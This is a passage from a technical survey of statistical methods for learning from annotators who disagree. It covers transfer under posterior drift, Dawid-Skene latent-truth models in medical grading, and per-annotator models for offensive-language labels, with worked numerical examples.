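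Cai and Wei tested their adaptive method on real data that suit the assumption of agreement. The task was to tell farmland from forest in satellite measurements, using 50 accurate expert labels and between 25 and 800 labels from a public map. The adaptive method beat a classifier trained on the pooled labels, most clearly with 100 to 400 public labels. But they didn't compare it with a classifier trained on the expert labels alone, so the test doesn't show whether the public labels helped.

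A smoother source can make transfer faster. Cai and Wei assume only that the target's probabilities vary smoothly. Liu, Li and Shang (2020), in *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model*, give the source a smoothness β_P of its own, alongside the target's β_Q. If β_P is greater than γβ_Q, and there are no target labels, the excess error falls as

$$n_P^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta_P}{\gamma(2\beta_P+d)}} \quad\text{instead of}\quad n_P^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta_Q}{2\gamma\beta_Q+d}}$$

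With β_P = β_Q = 1, γ = ½, d = 2 and α = 0, the exponents are −½ and −⅓, so halving the error takes four times as many source labels instead of eight. If β_P is at most γβ_Q, the source's smoothness does not improve the rate. This suggests that an annotator who labels similar texts alike can be a better source than an equally decisive one whose labels change abruptly between similar texts.

### Sources that draw the line elsewhere

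The assumption that everyone agrees on the more likely label rules out exactly the differences that make pooled training inaccurate. For one purpose, Scott drops this assumption and requires only that source and target rank the inputs in the same order.

Suppose that moderators have time to review 5% of comments and want to catch as many as possible that a certain annotator would call "offensive". The best choice is the 5% that the annotator is most likely to give that label. If two annotators rank comments in the same order by this probability, they share the same top 5%, even if one is stricter. The first annotator's labels are therefore enough to rank comments for the second, who has labelled nothing, and unlabelled comments are enough to set the cutoff. Scott proves that this works even if the two see different distributions of comments, as long as the first annotator's comments cover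 every kind that the second sees.

The ranking doesn't show where the second annotator starts saying "offensive". Finding that point requires labels from that annotator, but perhaps only a few. In *A linear adjustment-based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning*, Maity, Dutta and colleagues (2024) assume that the target's probabilities, on a suitable scale, equal the source's plus a linear adjustment.

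The earlier model of personal thresholds is a simple case, in which an annotator with threshold $t_a$ gives comment $x$ log-odds of $s(x) - t_a$. Going from an annotator with threshold 4 to one with threshold 6 subtracts 2 from the log-odds of every comment. If the first annotator has labelled enough comments to train a good model, only this difference remains to be learned for the second. Sixteen labels on comments near the second annotator's threshold would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.5. An adjustment that also varies with features of the comment, such as whether it contains a slur, needs more labels.

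Wang and Ning (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift*, model the boundary between the two labels instead of the probabilities. They assume that a known type of transformation with a few unknown parameters, such as a shift or rotation, brings the source's boundary close to the target's. This can cover the two readings of "toxic" described earlier, which a shared ranking cannot. On a chart of rudeness against how likely a comment is to drive people away, one annotator's boundary is vertical and the other's is horizontal, so a quarter turn, with a shift if needed, maps one onto the other.

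Their method trains a classifier on the source labels and splits the target labels in half. It uses the first half to find the transformation of the source classifier with the fewest errors, and to train another classifier from scratch. It then uses the second half to choose among the transformed classifier, the one trained from scratch and the original source classifier. This choice protects against negative transfer, in which source labels make predictions for the target worse.

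The protection is weak for annotators with few labels. With 20 target labels, only ten remain for the final choice. If two classifiers have true error rates of 30% and 40% and err independently, the worse one makes fewer mistakes on those ten texts about 24% of the time.

Source labels also become less useful as the target's own labels accumulate. Cai and Pu (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Regression*, study numerical outcomes, such as ratings. They first allow for a polynomial difference between source and target, so a colleague who rates everything one point higher is still a perfect guide. Whatever difference remains is the bias. A source improves the rate only if it has more data or a smoother pattern than the target, and if the bias is below

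$$n_Q^{-\frac{\beta_Q}{2\beta_Q+d}}$$

With β_Q = 1 and d = 2, this threshold is 0.32 for 100 target ratings and 0.10 for 10,000. Ignoring constants, a source with a bias of 0.2 stops improving the rate at 625 target ratings. In partial pooling, the influence of other people's labels also fades as the number of target ratings grows, but it never reaches zero.

Negative transfer is avoidable in some models even if the source is very different from the target. In *Transfer Learning Meets Functional Linear Regression*, Hu and Lin (2024) study prediction from curves, such as a measurement taken over time. They prove that their estimator does at least as well as the classical one that uses only target data, and better if the source and target are similar enough.

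### Why new training methods failed on tabular data

Results on tabular census and traffic data are less encouraging. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models on data from one place or period and tested them on data from another. Accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points for 169 pairs of source and target. In at least 80% of these pairs, most of the fall came from a change in P(Y|X).

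The study compared 22 methods on seven selected shifts, using more than 86,000 configurations. No method was consistently best. The performance of methods designed to protect against the worst case varied greatly with their settings, and methods that rebalance the data or aim for fairness did about as well as the ordinary tree-based model they started from. A 2025 revision of the study, with 45 methods and 172 pairs, again found that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones.

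These results do not contradict the claim that knowing the annotator improves predictions, because the methods in the study only change how a model learns from X and cannot supply information that X lacks. In one example from the study, a model trained to predict whether Californians earn more than $50,000 had an accuracy of 81.7% in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. After the researchers added a variable for how well each person speaks English, which X had lacked, accuracy was 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico, so the gap shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

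Annotator information M can play the same role as that variable. Liu and colleagues expect large changes in P(Y|X) to be rarer for text and images, because words and pixels usually contain most of what is needed to predict the label, unless the labels are very noisy. That is reasonable if the label describes the object in a photograph. But if the label is one person's opinion of a comment, every input lacks an important variable, because the comment contains no information about who will judge it.

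*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) proposes a similar remedy for tabular data. It uses a language model to turn each row into numerical features, and can add a description of where the data come from to make up for missing variables.

The model must also be able to learn the effect of the added information from the training data. English ability varies within California, so a model trained there can learn how it relates to income and apply this in Puerto Rico. A variable that only named the place would have the same value for everyone in the Californian data, so the model could learn nothing from it. Likewise, a new annotator's age or past answers can help predict their labels if the training data include people with similar ages or answers.

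## Medical grading: estimating each doctor's errors around one true answer

In medicine, the goal is usually to find out what is wrong with the patient, not to predict what a particular doctor would say. Latent-truth models therefore treat the doctors' labels as evidence about the patient. They assume that every case has one correct label, which is missing from the data, and that a doctor who gives any other label has made an error.

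### Error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate clinicians' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Their model gives each doctor j a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities

$$\theta^{(j)}_{kl} = P(\text{doctor } j \text{ answers } l \mid \text{the true class is } k)$$

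Each row gives the probabilities of the doctor's possible labels for cases of one true class, so it adds up to 1. With only two classes, "ill" and "healthy", two numbers describe the whole matrix. Sensitivity is the probability that the doctor calls an ill patient ill, and specificity is the probability that the doctor calls a healthy patient healthy.

The model also assumes that doctors err independently of each other once the true class is fixed. If $\pi_k$ is the share of patients in class k and $y_{ij}$ is doctor j's label for patient i, the probability of all the labels for that patient is

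$$\sum_k \pi_k \prod_j \theta^{(j)}_{k\,y_{ij}}$$

If the true classes were known, the error rates would follow from simple counting. If the error rates were known, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each true class. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations:

1. Give each patient a provisional probability of being ill, equal to the share of doctors who said "ill".
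2. Estimate the doctors' error rates and the share of ill patients by counting. A patient with a probability of 0.67 counts as 0.67 of an ill patient and 0.33 of a healthy one. This is the maximisation step.
3. Recalculate every patient's probability from the new error rates. This is the expectation step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Here is one round for three invented doctors and six patients.

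| Patient | A | B | C | Starting probability of "ill" | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ill | ill | ill | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 2 | ill | ill | healthy | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 3 | ill | healthy | ill | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 4 | healthy | healthy | ill | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 5 | healthy | healthy | healthy | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 6 | healthy | healthy | healthy | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The starting probabilities add up to 2.67 ill patients, or 44% of the six. Doctor A said "ill" for patients 1, 2 and 3, who together count as 2.33 ill patients, so A's sensitivity is 2.33/2.67 = 0.875. A's specificity, calculated the same way, is 0.80. B's sensitivity and specificity are 0.625 and 0.90, and C's are 0.75 and 0.70.

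For patient 3, A and C said "ill" and B said "healthy". The expectation step compares

$$0.444 \times 0.875 \times 0.375 \times 0.75 = 0.109 \quad\text{(ill)}$$

$$0.556 \times 0.20 \times 0.90 \times 0.30 = 0.030 \quad\text{(healthy)}$$

and the new probability is 0.109/(0.109 + 0.030) = 0.78. Patients 2 and 3 both started at 0.67, but patient 2 is now more likely to be ill. B seldom calls a healthy patient ill, so an "ill" from B is stronger evidence than one from C.

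No round can make the observed labels less probable under the model, which is why Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure". It can still settle on a local optimum rather than the best solution overall. Its estimates can also be overconfident. In the example, further rounds push A's estimated sensitivity and specificity towards 1, although six patients are far too few to show that A never errs.

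Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, found such extreme estimates in Dawid and Skene's original results, which were based on five anaesthetists' ratings of 45 patients' health before surgery, using a four-point scale. They refitted the model with a weak prior assumption that doctors are right about 60% of the time. This lowered the first anaesthetist's estimated probability of recognising a patient in the first category from 1 to 0.86. Most errors were one point on the scale, and the model gave one category a probability close to 1 for 40 of the 45 patients.

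That certainty may be too high, because the first anaesthetist rated every patient three times, several weeks apart, and the model treats the three ratings as independent evidence. If this anaesthetist has a settled but unusual view of a patient, the model counts that view three times.

When doctors differ in threshold, their confusion matrices show higher sensitivity for some and higher specificity for others. Pullin and colleagues also fitted the model to 3,689 dental X-rays, which five dentists had checked for cavities. Four of the dentists were very accurate on healthy teeth and worse on decayed ones, while the fifth was better on decayed teeth. For 789 teeth, only the fifth dentist saw a cavity. This pattern would arise if the fifth dentist diagnosed cavities on weaker signs, although the model represents that only as a different set of errors.

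On a five-grade scale, each doctor's confusion matrix has 20 free parameters, too many to estimate from a few dozen labels. Silviu Paun and colleagues (2018) therefore applied partial pooling to the matrices, which generally improved predictions, according to Pullin and colleagues.

### Learning the classifier at the same time

Dawid and Skene's method uses only the labels, not the X-ray or scan. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) added a classifier that predicts the true class from image features. In the expectation step, its prediction for each patient replaces the overall share of ill patients. In the maximisation step, the classifier trains on the current probabilities as if they were labels.

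Suppose patient 3's scan looks healthy and the classifier gives a 10% probability of illness. With the same error rates as before, the patient's probability of being ill falls from 0.78 to 0.34, so the estimate now favors healthy even though two of the three doctors said the patient was ill.

Raykar and colleagues also show how much each doctor counts. Changing a doctor's label from "healthy" to "ill" raises the log-odds of illness by

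$$\ln\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{sensitivity}}+\ln\frac{\text{specificity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

This weight is 3.3 for A, 2.7 for B and 1.9 for C. It is zero for a doctor with 50% sensitivity and 50% specificity, and negative for one who is wrong more often than chance.

The method was tested on 2,115 lesions from mammograms, whose true status was known from biopsy, with labels from five simulated radiologists, two good and three poor. It reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.913, where AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. Training on majority votes gave 0.882, and training on the biopsy results gave 0.915. The simulation favours the method because the radiologists' errors were generated to follow the method's assumptions.

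The test with four real radiologists covered 75 breast lesions, 28 of them malignant. The method's AUC was 0.879, compared with 0.828 for a classifier trained on majority votes and 0.909 for one trained on biopsy results. With so few malignant lesions, each figure has a standard error of about 0.05, so this is weak evidence for the method. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that real radiologists violate two of its assumptions. Some are better at certain kinds of lesion, and errors are correlated across radiologists because nearly all of them recognise an advanced cancer.

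Filipe Rodrigues and Francisco Pereira (2018) brought the idea to neural networks with their crowd layer. As Xu and Jurgens describe it, the method adds a layer for each annotator on top of a shared network and learns that annotator's reliability and bias by backpropagation, the usual way of training a network. In the simplest case, this layer works like a confusion matrix. If the network gives a scan a 70% probability of illness, it predicts that doctor B will say "ill" with probability

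$$0.7 \times 0.625+0.3 \times 0.10 = 0.47$$

Training compares 0.47 with B's actual label and adjusts the matrix and the network together rather than in alternating steps. After training, the shared network makes the diagnosis without the annotators' layers.

### A separate output for each doctor

*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) took a less restrictive approach to diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. Doctors grade photographs of the back of the eye on a five-point scale, from no disease to the most advanced form. Two doctors gave the same photograph different grades 44.6% of the time, and a doctor who graded a photograph twice changed the grade 29.3% of the time. The difference is about a third of all disagreement between doctors, compared with a fifth for offensive language in the test by Abercrombie and colleagues, so retinopathy grades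 may contain more stable differences between people. But the photographs that doctors graded twice may not be typical.

The training set had 126,522 photographs from 54 ophthalmologists, some of them in their last year of training. Most doctors had graded only a small fraction of the photographs. Guan and colleagues gave a separate output to each of the 30 doctors with at least 1,000 graded photographs and one shared output to the other 24. All 31 outputs sat on the same image network. If I is the set of doctors who graded a photograph, $l_i$ is doctor i's grade and $p_i$ is the network's prediction of it, the loss for the photograph is

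$$\sum_{i \in I} \ell(p_i,\, l_i)$$

Training on a photograph updates only the outputs for doctors who graded it. Unlike a confusion matrix, a separate output for each doctor can represent a doctor's tendency to overgrade one kind of photograph and undergrade another.

To make a diagnosis, the simplest version averages the 31 predictions. A better version learns a weight $w_i$ for each doctor in a second phase, with the network and its outputs frozen. For each training photograph, it predicts the average grade of the doctors who graded it, using only the outputs for those who did not:

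$$\frac{\sum_{i \notin I} w_i\, p_i}{\sum_{i \notin I} w_i} \quad\text{should match}\quad \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} l_i$$

A doctor's output gains weight if it helps predict what colleagues say. It can also gain weight if its errors differ from those of the other outputs, since differing errors partly cancel out in the average.

For the test, three retina specialists graded 3,547 photographs and discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. None of the specialists' grades were in the training data. The table shows the share of wrong answers, averaged over ten training runs. The last column shows errors in judging whether the disease is at least moderate, a common threshold for referring a patient.

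| Method | Five grades | Refer or not |
|---|---|---|
| One output, trained on average opinions | 23.83% | 9.92% |
| One output, trained on labels from an EM method | 23.74% | 10.12% |
| Output for each doctor, equal weights | 21.86% | 9.75% |
| Output for each doctor, learned weights | 20.58% | 9.07% |
| Output for each doctor, weights that vary by image | 20.63% | 9.12% |

Modelling the doctors separately and learning their weights cut the error rate by 3.25 percentage points, or about one-seventh. Estimating the doctors' reliability first and then training on corrected labels hardly helped, perhaps because few doctors graded each photograph, leaving few grades from which to correct each label.

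Guan and colleagues attribute the gain from separate outputs to the extra information about who gave which grade. Part of the gain may have a simpler cause, which is that averaging the 31 outputs equally gives each the same influence, whereas training on average opinions gives the most influence to the doctors who graded the most photographs. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

The final classifier takes only the photograph as input, so its error on the doctors' own labels can't fall below the Bayes risk of pooled training. The test instead compares its predictions with the specialists' verdicts, and knowing which doctor gave each training label can help it approximate those verdicts better. In subjective tasks, which have no specialist committee, the individual outputs can themselves serve as predictions.

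### Telling a doctor's style from a slip

Many medical labels are outlines drawn around a tumour or mole on an image. The usual measure of agreement between two outlines is the Dice score, which is twice the overlapping area divided by the sum of the two areas. It is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (2025) compares 5,111 outlines by 15 annotators on 2,394 images. The score exceeded 0.90 for only 818 images, about a third, and was zero for 23.

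*Learning from Disagreement* (2025) attributes such differences to two sources. When the same clinician outlines an image again, the line moves by about one to five pixels, which the paper treats as random error. Differences between experts often exceed five pixels, and the paper treats these as diagnostic preferences that a model should preserve. Having each clinician repeat the outline is the right way to tell the two apart. The size of a difference alone is a poor guide, because a clinician may always draw the line three pixels too far out, and a random error can be large.

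*Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process* (2026) builds the distinction into its model. The image determines a reference score for each pixel on the log-odds scale, and each annotator adds a personal bias and a personal amount of random variation. The probability that a given annotator marks the pixel then has an explicit formula, which makes the effects of bias and variation easy to examine.

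A simplified version shows why the two need separate terms. Suppose that an annotator marks a pixel as tumour if the total score is above zero, and that all random variation is normally distributed. With a reference score of μ, an annotator bias of b and a total variance of v,

$$P(\text{tumour}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu+b}{\sqrt{v}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With μ = 1, b = 0 and v = 1, the probability is 0.84. Raising the variance to 4 lowers it to 0.69, but "tumour" remains the more likely label, as it does for any variance. A bias of −1.5 with the original variance lowers it to 0.31 and changes the more likely label. Bias therefore acts like the personal thresholds described earlier, and variance like random slips.

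The reference score is harder to interpret because, in the simplified model, adding 1 to every reference score and subtracting 1 from every annotator's bias leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Comparing the outlines can show that one doctor draws wider than another, but not which is closer to the edge of the tumour.

### When the majority becomes the truth

Dawid and Skene's model has a similar ambiguity. If the hidden classes "ill" and "healthy" are swapped and every confusion matrix is changed to match, the model predicts the same labels but treats good doctors as nearly always wrong. Starting the estimation from the majority vote usually prevents this. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the manual for the statistical software Stan, instead recommends a prior that favours annotators who do better than chance. Some methods replace this preference with a fixed assumption.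 *When Annotators Disagree*, by Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, assumes that all annotators share one confusion matrix and give each true class its correct label more than half the time.

These assumptions are reasonable if disagreement comes from error, but they fail under posterior drift. Suppose five annotators label 100 comments as offensive or not. They all agree on 50. On the other 50, the same three say "yes" and the other two say "no", because the two camps have different standards and everyone applies their own perfectly.

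EM gives the following results when we fit a latent-truth model with one accuracy per annotator and assume that both answers are equally likely beforehand.

| Round | Accuracy of the three | Accuracy of the two | Probability of "yes" on a disputed comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.9999 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the first round, the two dissenters are right on the 50 agreed comments and count as 40% right on the rest, for an accuracy of 70%. This slightly lower accuracy reduces their influence, so the majority looks more reliable, and the dissenters' influence falls further. By the third round, their estimated accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing, and the model gives them zero weight even though their labels are perfectly consistent.

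A better search for the optimum would not help. If the three are always right and the two guess, the labels of each comment have a probability of ½ × (½)² = 1/8 under the model. The probability falls to ½ × (½)³ = 1/16 if the two are always right and the three guess. The first explanation fits better only because fewer people are guessing under it.

Full confusion matrices describe the dissenters' labels more precisely, but still treat their disagreement with the majority as error. Suppose 25 of the 50 agreed comments are offensive, and the model assigns the majority's label, "offensive", to the 50 disputed ones. That makes 75 offensive comments, of which the dissenters label only 25 as offensive, so their estimated sensitivity is one third and their specificity is 1. The low sensitivity reflects their stricter definition of "offensive", not a failure to notice offensive comments.

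Two people who were right half the time by chance would agree with each other on about half of the comments, but these two agree on all 100. Pullin and colleagues' software can simulate new labels from a fitted model, and comparing how often each pair agrees in the simulated and real labels would expose the problem. This comparison would not show whether the two people share a standard or a mistake.

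### One truth for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, repair the model by allowing each group of annotators its own truth. Annotator j in group k gives the group's true label $T_{ik}$ for item i with probability $\theta_j$, the annotator's competence. Otherwise the annotator "spams", choosing label y with a personal probability $\xi_j(y)$. Hence

$$P(y_{ij}=y) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[y=T_{ik}]+(1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(y)$$

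where the bracket is 1 if y is the group's true label and 0 otherwise. If the model knows which camp each of the five annotators belongs to, it can give all of them a competence of 1. The probability of each comment's labels rises from 1/8 to 1/4, since the only remaining uncertainty is about the two groups' truths.

Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, who labelled 500 items with five labels each. They varied how often the groups disagreed and how often annotators ignored their group's view. As the groups disagreed more, Dawid and Skene's model, Raykar and colleagues' model and three other methods became less accurate about the minority's view, while NUTMEG still recovered most of it. NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes one truth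 per item.

The simulation favors NUTMEG because the data follow NUTMEG's assumptions and because NUTMEG receives each annotator's group as input, while the five rival methods do not. A majority vote within each group would have been a fairer baseline.

Small groups also remain difficult. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's view, but at 10%, even 15 labels were too few. The main reason is that many items get no label from anyone in the minority. With five random annotators per item, this happens for about 17% of items when the minority is 30% and 59% when it is 10%.

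To test NUTMEG on real ratings, Ivey and colleagues grouped annotators by gender, age, race or education, trained language models on NUTMEG's labels, and compared the predictions with the labels of new annotators from the same groups. For politeness, the predictions were closer to the new annotators' labels than those of models trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or unaggregated labels, but for offensiveness the differences were not significant. The model for unaggregated labels had a separate output for every annotator, so each output had far fewer labels to train on. This may explain why even majority votes beat unaggregated labels on politeness, which seems to conflict with the finding that vote shares are a better target than votes.

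The offensiveness result suggests a limit to the repair. Ivey and colleagues read the comments and found that some annotators might object to an encouraging remark because of vulgar language, while others might excuse an unkind one as sarcasm. These differences need not follow age or gender. NUTMEG treats any departure from the group's truth as spam, so if each group contains annotators of both kinds, the minority in each group loses its weight, as the two dissenters did. This is a serious concern when demographics explain as little of the variation as they did in the chatbot safety ratings.

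### When one truth is the right assumption

Assuming one true answer makes sense if something other than the annotators' opinions could settle a dispute. Whether a lesion is malignant is a fact about the tissue. If three radiologists say "benign", two say "malignant" and a biopsy finds cancer, the three were wrong, however consistently they applied their criteria. Treating each group's answer as correct for that group would preserve the mistake. The same is true of cavities, since a dentist can open the tooth to check.

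The true answer is less clear in other medical cases. Retinopathy grades depend on the lesions visible in the photograph, so a careful committee can correct many errors, but its verdict is still a judgment. The true answer is even less clear in the data first used for latent-truth models, in which anaesthetists rated patients' general health on a four-point scale. No later test could show that a patient belonged in the second category rather than the third. Raykar and colleagues note that even a biopsy sometimes fails to show whether a lesion is cancer.

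A latent-truth model may also fail to find the true answer even when one exists. Suppose the five annotators are radiologists, and three of them learned the same mistaken rule from the same teacher. The five radiologists' labels could look exactly like those of the five people who judged the comments. The model would then follow the majority again and give no weight to the two who were right.

When two radiologists disagree with the majority, a few biopsies can show who is right, even if thousands of labels cannot. If ten disputed lesions, chosen at random, all turn out as the two radiologists said, that is strong evidence against the majority. Training that ignores label noise also cannot determine from the labels alone which group is right.

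Some disagreements between doctors would remain even if every lesion were biopsied. Two radiologists may both estimate a 10% risk of cancer but disagree about whether to biopsy or wait. The biopsy shows whether the lesion was malignant, but not what level of risk justifies the procedure. A model can estimate risk using biopsy results as the one true answer for all doctors, and let the threshold for biopsy vary between doctors or patients.

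## Offensive language: one model with an output for each annotator

When two annotators disagree about whether a post is hateful, no test comparable to a biopsy can later show who was right, so many methods for detecting offensive language predict each annotator's label. A common design uses a shared network with a separate output for each annotator, similar to the one Guan and colleagues used for ophthalmologists.

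### A shared encoder with separate outputs

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built this design on BERT, a language model that turns a text x into a list of 768 numbers, h(x). All annotators share this encoder. Annotator j also has a personal output layer, which for a yes-or-no label amounts to

$$P(\text{hate} \mid x, j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_j \cdot h(x)+b_j)}}$$

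where $w_j$ is a list of 768 weights and $b_j$ is a single number. Two annotators with the same weights but different values of $b_j$ rank all posts alike and differ only in threshold. With different weights, they can also rank posts differently, like the two readers of "toxic" described earlier.

No annotator labels every post, so the loss for a post covers only the annotators who labelled it, as it did for the ophthalmologists. Training on the post changes only the encoder and those annotators' output layers. An annotator with few labels therefore benefits from everyone's labels through the encoder, but unlike partial pooling, this model does not pull that annotator's output layer towards the average.

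The main test used the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators supplied 86,529 labels, about three per post. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared their design with a model trained on majority votes, with 18 entirely separate models, and with a single layer that has 18 outputs. The designs that make 18 predictions take a vote among them to predict the majority vote. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful according to the labels) with recall (the share of hateful posts that the model flags).

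| Model | F1 on majority votes | F1 on individual labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority votes | 57.3 | | 20.5 minutes |
| 18 separate models | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared encoder, one layer with 18 outputs | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 minutes |
| Shared encoder, 18 separate layers | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 minutes |

A model can predict majority votes better when it trains on each annotator's labels instead of on the votes. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that this is because the votes are inconsistent. With only three annotators per post, two posts that contain the same phrase can get opposite majority labels because different people labelled them, even if each annotator applied a fixed standard. Each separate output trains on one person's labels, which are more consistent.

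The gain of 2.2 points is weak evidence for this explanation. As the paper describes them, the last two designs can produce exactly the same predictions for yes-or-no labels, yet their scores differ by 2.6 points, so training details affect the score as much as the difference being tested. The model trained on majority votes also had higher recall (69% against 60%) and lower precision (50% against 59%), a trade-off some moderators would prefer.

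The empty cell in the table matters more because, without the majority-vote model's score on individual labels, the experiment can't show how much knowing an annotator's identity improves predictions for that annotator. In the theory, this improvement is the gap between R_pool and R_DI.

Separate outputs also need enough labels per person. In GoEmotions, a set of Reddit posts with emotion labels from 82 annotators, 29 annotators had fewer than 1,000 training labels and six had fewer than 100. Only 1.6% of labels were for fear, so 100 labels would typically include one or two examples of it, and some outputs had none. Separate outputs beat the majority-vote model on two of six emotions with all the annotators, and on four of six with the 53 who had more than 1,000 labels. The ranges of scores largely overlapped in both cases.

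### Disagreement between outputs as a measure of uncertainty

If k of n outputs call a post hateful, the variance of their answers is

$$\frac{k(n-k)}{n^2}$$

The variance of the outputs is zero when they all agree and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly. For the post "Are the democrats guilty of treason?", seven of the 18 outputs predicted "hate", which gives a variance of 0.24.

On the Gab posts, the variance averaged 0.049 when the predicted majority label was correct and 0.170 when it was wrong. The variance was most informative for posts predicted to be non-hateful, averaging 0.040 when the prediction was correct and 0.141 when the post was hate speech. A moderation system could therefore send non-hateful predictions with high variance to a person for review.

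The variance also tracked the annotators' real disagreement better than two standard measures of a single model's uncertainty. However, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also trained a model to predict the amount of disagreement directly, and it did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47. Separate outputs are therefore unnecessary for finding contested posts, but they are still useful because they also predict who will disagree.

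The measure can miss random disagreement entirely. If every annotator calls a post hateful with probability 0.4, every output should be "not hateful" and their variance should be zero, although two annotators would disagree about the post 48% of the time.

*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a public competition called Learning With Disagreements, used soft labels, the share of annotators who chose each answer. One analysis grouped soft labels into bands. Predictions fell in the right band for 84% of the items that at least four in five annotators labelled 0, but for only 45% of the items that at least four in five labelled 1. Predictions for divided items often fell in a neighbouring band. Even a correct soft label doesn't show which annotators chose which answer. If equal numbers of men and women labelled every item, for example, swapping the men's answers with the women's would leave the soft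 labels unchanged.

The competition paper also attributes over 65% of the annotator disagreement in one of its datasets to subjective judgment, about 20% to ambiguous text, 15% to missing information and less than 1% to carelessness. This is hard to reconcile with the repeated labels collected by Abercrombie and colleagues, which suggested that only about a fifth of disagreement over offensive language was stable. Both findings could be right, because people who change their answers after two weeks need not be careless, but then "subjective" disagreement includes much that a model of the annotator can't predict.

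### Scores against individual opinions

Toxicity classifiers often look excellent in tests because the test labels are majority votes. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, instead score a classifier against each annotator's primary label, the answer that person would give most often if asked repeatedly. This requires an estimate of how often people depart from their primary labels. If the probability is p, two answers from the same person conflict when exactly one of them departs, so the rate of self-contradiction is

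$$r = 2p(1-p), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

Their main dataset comes from Jigsaw, a Google unit, and has 1.8 million comments and about 100,000 repeated answers. Where 55% to 60% of the labels were "toxic", annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p is about 0.18. If a share q of the observed labels is "toxic", the share of primary labels is

$$q^* = \frac{q-p}{1-2p}$$

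If 60% of a comment's labels are "toxic", about 65% of its primary labels are "toxic", so most of the split remains after the slips are removed. Two random annotators disagree about such a comment 48% of the time. By the identity for repeated answers, the persistent part of this disagreement is 48 − 29 = 19 points. That is two-fifths of the total, twice the share that Abercrombie and colleagues' data imply.

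The paper's best-known result is a fall in AUC on the Jigsaw data from 0.95 to 0.73, but the two figures come from different classifiers. The best published model scored 0.95 against majority votes, while a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's answer scored 0.73 against primary labels. One real model, scored against both sets of labels, showed a similar fall, from 0.973 to 0.726, and its recall fell from 0.83 to 0.50.

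Gordon and colleagues present the hypothetical classifier's scores as the highest that any classifier could reach. This is true of accuracy but not of AUC, because a classifier that ranks comments by the share of people who find them toxic can have a higher AUC than one that only answers yes or no. The hypothetical classifier's recall of 0.49 means that about half of all stable "toxic" opinions concern comments that the majority doesn't consider toxic.

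The accuracy limit was 99.7% for choosing the meaning of a word in a sentence, 79.5% for rating adult content on web pages and 62.6% for judging the credibility of articles. The last figure comes from only 50 articles, and there were no repeated answers, so the researchers had to estimate the slips from patterns across annotators. In the theory's terms, each limit is 1 − R_pool after removing slips, and a classifier that also receives the identity of the person asking can exceed it.

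The correction for slips is only approximate. In 2,662 cases, an annotator answered the same question at least three times, which gives a better estimate of the primary label. The correction closed only 27% of the gap between the accuracy measured with one answer from each person and the accuracy measured with these better labels.

### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) predict individual labels so that a moderator can decide whose opinions count. They trained their model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. Most of the 17,280 annotators had rated only about 20 comments, too few to fit 769 numbers per annotator reliably. The model instead learns 32 numbers for each annotator, called an annotator embedding. It combines this with embeddings of the annotator's groups, such as gender, race and political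 affiliation, and with features of the comment.

The researchers measured the average distance between predicted and actual ratings on 5,000 new comments. It was 0.90 for a model given only the comment, 0.81 for one also given the annotator's groups, and 0.61 for one given both the groups and the individual annotator. Adding the individual annotator therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. The gain was especially large for Black annotators, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

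To judge a new comment, the system works as follows:

1. A moderator assigns twelve seats, for example six to women and six to men, or four to Black women.
2. The system draws 100 juries of real annotators who fit the description.
3. It predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury.
4. The median of the 100 averages is the verdict, and the comment counts as toxic if this is at least 1.

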